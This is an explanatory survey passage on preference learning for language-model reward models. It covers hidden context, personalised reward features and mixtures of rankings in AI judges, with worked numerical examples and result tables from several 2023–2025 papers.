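*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity, and another is the criterion the annotator had in mind.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and perhaps 80% of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while the other 20% rely on it. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers a high-income student's benefit by 1 unit and raises a low-income student's by 10. The average user then gains 1.2 units. But a Bradley-Terry model learns only that 80% prefer the answer without the grant, so it gives that answer a reward 1.39 higher.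 With $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy's odds of mentioning the grant are about a millionth of the reference model's.

More votes wouldn't help, because everybody would vote the same way even if low-income students gained only 1 unit, which would leave the average user 0.6 units worse off. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal which response has the higher average benefit. A GPM trained on these votes has the same problem, because two responses can't form a cycle and the von Neumann winner is always the one the majority prefers.

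A Bradley-Terry fit to evenly spread comparisons ranks responses by total wins, which Siththaranjan and colleagues identify as a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule can give annotators a reason to lie. Suppose 60% of them rank three responses A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so B gets the highest reward. If the larger group pretends to rank B last, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first. A GPM has an advantage because it can represent the majorities for A over B and C using the honest votes.

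### A reward for each person

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume that people care about the same qualities but weigh them differently. Their model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, the reward features. Each person $h$ has a list of weights $\mathbf w_h$, and the prediction is an ordinary Bradley-Terry one:

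$$r_h(x,y)=\mathbf w_h\cdot\phi(x,y),\qquad P_h(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r_h(x,A)-r_h(x,B)\big).$$

Suppose the features are detail and simplicity, and that response A scores 3 on detail and 1 on simplicity, while response B scores 1 and 2. A reader who cares only about detail prefers A with 88% probability, and one who cares only about simplicity prefers B with 73% probability. ArmoRM also uses a weighted sum of qualities, but its weights depend on the prompt and are the same for every reader. If each reader has their own weights, each still has a ranking, but the majority preferences across readers can form a cycle.

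Every comparison in the training data needs an anonymous rater ID. Training fits the features and all the raters' weights together. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights, using a few of their choices.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) arrived at nearly the same design in *LoRe* at about the same time. Each person's reward is a weighted average of a few basis rewards, with weights that can't be negative and must sum to 1. The language model also stays frozen in their experiments, and they train only a linear layer on the 4,096 internal numbers that an existing reward model computes for each response.

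Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, model diverse preferences without rater IDs. For each pair of responses, they subtract the losing response's internal representation from the winner's. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction serves as a scalar reward. To adapt to a user, the method tests every direction on a handful of that user's choices and gives the most weight to the directions that best predict those choices.

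Their mathematical argument for this doesn't work. They centre the differences on zero and look for the weights $\mathbf w$ that maximise a Bradley-Terry objective with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. For small rewards, the condition for a maximum is

$$\Sigma\,\mathbf w=-8\lambda\,\mathbf w,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences. Luo and colleagues write the factor with an unspecified constant, which hides the minus sign. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $\mathbf w=0$. The components are therefore directions in which winners and losers differ a lot, and people needn't prefer either end of them. In practice the first component does surprisingly well. With a Gemma-2B reward model it scored 73.5% on RewardBench, against 73.3% for a trained reward head.

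### How much does personalisation gain?

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single Bradley-Terry reward on the same frozen model. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for people who were not in the training data.

| Data | Known choices per new user | Single reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Simulated users, fairly similar | 9 | 93.1 | 96.1 |
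| Reddit summaries, 100 choices per training worker | 50 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 choices per training worker | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

The data in the last three rows come from real people: 40 paid workers for the summaries and 1,286 participants for PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots. These gains are much larger than the GPM's gains over a well-tuned scalar baseline on RewardBench, though the tests are too different to compare directly.

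Some of LoRe's gain may not come from modeling individual people. On the summaries, its lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training worker supplied 50 more choices, mostly because the single reward improved. On PRISM, LoRe gained 10 points from about four choices per person, which provide very little information about anyone's taste. The training set had only about 2,500 choices, so LoRe may have learned a better general reward from scarce data. Predicting each person's choices with somebody else's weights would show how much of the lead depends on using that person's own weights.

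Luo and colleagues ran a useful check of this kind by replacing their principal components with random directions. Their RPR test treats each criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour, as if it were a user. The adaptive methods used five labelled pairs per criterion on RPR and 15 per category on RewardBench, while the trained single head used none. The random column shows the better result from two ways of drawing the directions.

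| Test and base model | Single head | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma-2B | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| RPR, Llama-3-8B | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

With Gemma, random directions produce about 70% of the gain, so most of the gain comes from having a few examples of the criterion. Principal components matter more with Llama.

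Barreto and colleagues found that rater IDs were essential in their test. They defined 13 measurable features, such as a response's length and number of adverbs, and simulated users who liked or disliked each one. From ten choices by a new user, their model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten choices was no better than not adapting at all, presumably because training on everyone's pooled choices had kept only the features that people agree on. But these simulated users disagree in far simpler ways than real ones. When the researchers used existing reward models as stand-ins for people, their method matched the baselines in some cases and beat them in others.

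They also prove a bound that shows whom to ask. With $m$ raters and $n$ choices from each, the gap between training error and error on the whole population is at most roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

where the two terms measure how much the loss varies within one rater's choices and between raters. More choices from the same raters reduce only the first term. If the two variances are equal, a developer with a budget of 10,000 choices gets a bound about three times smaller from 1,000 raters than from 100. The bound is lowest with one choice per rater, but a single choice is hardly enough to learn anybody's weights.

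### Several rankings inside one judge

A language model judge's choices might come from several consistent rankings, even though there is no group of annotators behind each answer. Chawla and colleagues propose this as an explanation for the violations they found in seven open-weight models. They varied the order and wording, and labelled the items with random letters so that a bias toward "A" couldn't affect the result.

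They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}\pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right].$$

For each comparison, the judge picks ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then chooses either option with equal probability in a fraction $\alpha_k$ of cases and otherwise follows the scores $\theta_k$. The combined preferences can form a cycle, as with Condorcet's voters.

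The fit also gives an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight. For dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, it ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For human votes on the same dilemmas, it was 2.6. The largest component of the human fit, with 59% of the weight, tends to favor children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over them. These weights are shares of comparisons, not people, because the pooled votes don't record who cast them.

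To test prediction, the researchers hid every vote on a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and on comparing isotopes by half-life. They report the sizes of the gains only in a plot. They attribute the small gains on jokes and city populations to data that nearly fit one ranking. But their fits have about three or more effective rankings for several models on those tasks, so extra rankings don't always improve prediction.

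The mixture also does not explain every inconsistency. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking, although the earlier test had rejected any single ranking even with the wording and order held fixed. One of the eight, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, has some of the largest violations in the study. Correlated noise or a true cyclic preference might explain these cases.

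Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with single rankings, so the results don't show that it beats a cyclic model. It would be easy to compare the two fairly on the same held-out pairs, because they can have similar numbers of free parameters. For 50 items, a mixture of five rankings has 254, and preference embeddings with six coordinates have 279.

The extra rankings aren't always worth preserving, either. DeepSeek-R1 14B puts Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the largest one, so a reward model that reproduced every ranking would reproduce a factual error.

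### Telling a cycle from a mixture

Pooled votes can sometimes rule out a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. As with Tversky's gambles, the shares of votes preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A can total at most 2 under such a mixture, because each Bradley-Terry model is a random choice among rankings. If the total stayed above 2 over many votes, a GPM could fit the shares but no mixture could.

Pooled votes can't always show whether a cycle comes from disagreement between people with consistent rankings or from people whose own preferences are cyclic. With three responses, some mixture of consistent rankings reproduces any vote shares that add up to at most 2 in each direction around the cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). Condorcet's cycle meets this condition, so it fits both explanations.

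The two explanations differ in what they predict about one person. In Condorcet's example, only the voter with the ranking B-C-A prefers B to A. If somebody prefers B to A, a mixture that tracks people therefore predicts with certainty that this person also prefers C to A. A GPM still predicts a 67% chance, because it has no input for the person's earlier choice.

The best data would therefore come from asking the same people about all three pairs, several times and on different days:

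- If people hold fixed rankings like Condorcet's, nobody's three choices form a cycle.
- If each choice independently follows the two-thirds shares, a third of the sets of three do, and different ones each time.
- If a person has a true cyclic preference, the same cycle keeps coming back.

Each worker in the Reddit data has an ID and labelled about 4,000 pairs, so the data may already contain some of this evidence if enough workers compared three summaries of the same post.

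A researcher could test an AI judge by asking for all three comparisons in one conversation. If the judge adopts one ranking per conversation, its answers should be consistent within each conversation and differ across conversations. But a judge that can read its earlier answers may stick to them just to be consistent. Comparing the results with separate conversations that start from the same stated values would help distinguish these explanations.

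### What should the policy do?

When people split 51% to 49%, the equilibrium policy never gives the minority the answer it prefers. Sampling answers in proportion to their support is no better, because it gives each person the answer they don't want about half the time. Barreto and colleagues therefore argue for choosing an answer only after learning who is asking. With a good personal reward, each reader gets the answer they prefer, so the low-income student gets the information about the grant. Ordinary RLHF or best-of-N sampling can use such a reward without any game between policies.

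This works only when the policy has some of the user's choices to learn from and may give different people different answers. A new user, a public document or a company's standard reply needs one answer for everybody, so someone has to decide how to combine the rewards. Averaging them produces a scalar again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes another option in its survey of personalised rewards, which is to train for whichever group does worst. Both methods need everyone's rewards to be on the same scale, and pairwise choices don't provide that. A large Bradley-Terry gap may mean only that a person chooses consistently.

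Majority votes don't need a common scale, but they make cycles possible again, so a GPM and its equilibrium are most useful here. A developer who has personal rewards can still use this approach by working out every majority, including any cycle, and then computing the von Neumann winner. Personal rewards can't be recovered from a table of majorities, because it doesn't show who voted for what. Personal scalar rewards fail only if individuals have cyclic preferences of their own, as some of Tversky's students did.

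When nobody recorded the context of each judgment, a policy can at least be trained to avoid responses that might score badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that outputs a range of possible rewards for each response. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data ranked the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They tested only the reward model's rankings and did not train a policy on it.

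That version of their model can even express a cycle. Suppose the first response's reward is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, the second's 1, 6 or 8, and the third's 3, 5 or 7, so all three average 5. If the model draws each reward independently, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.
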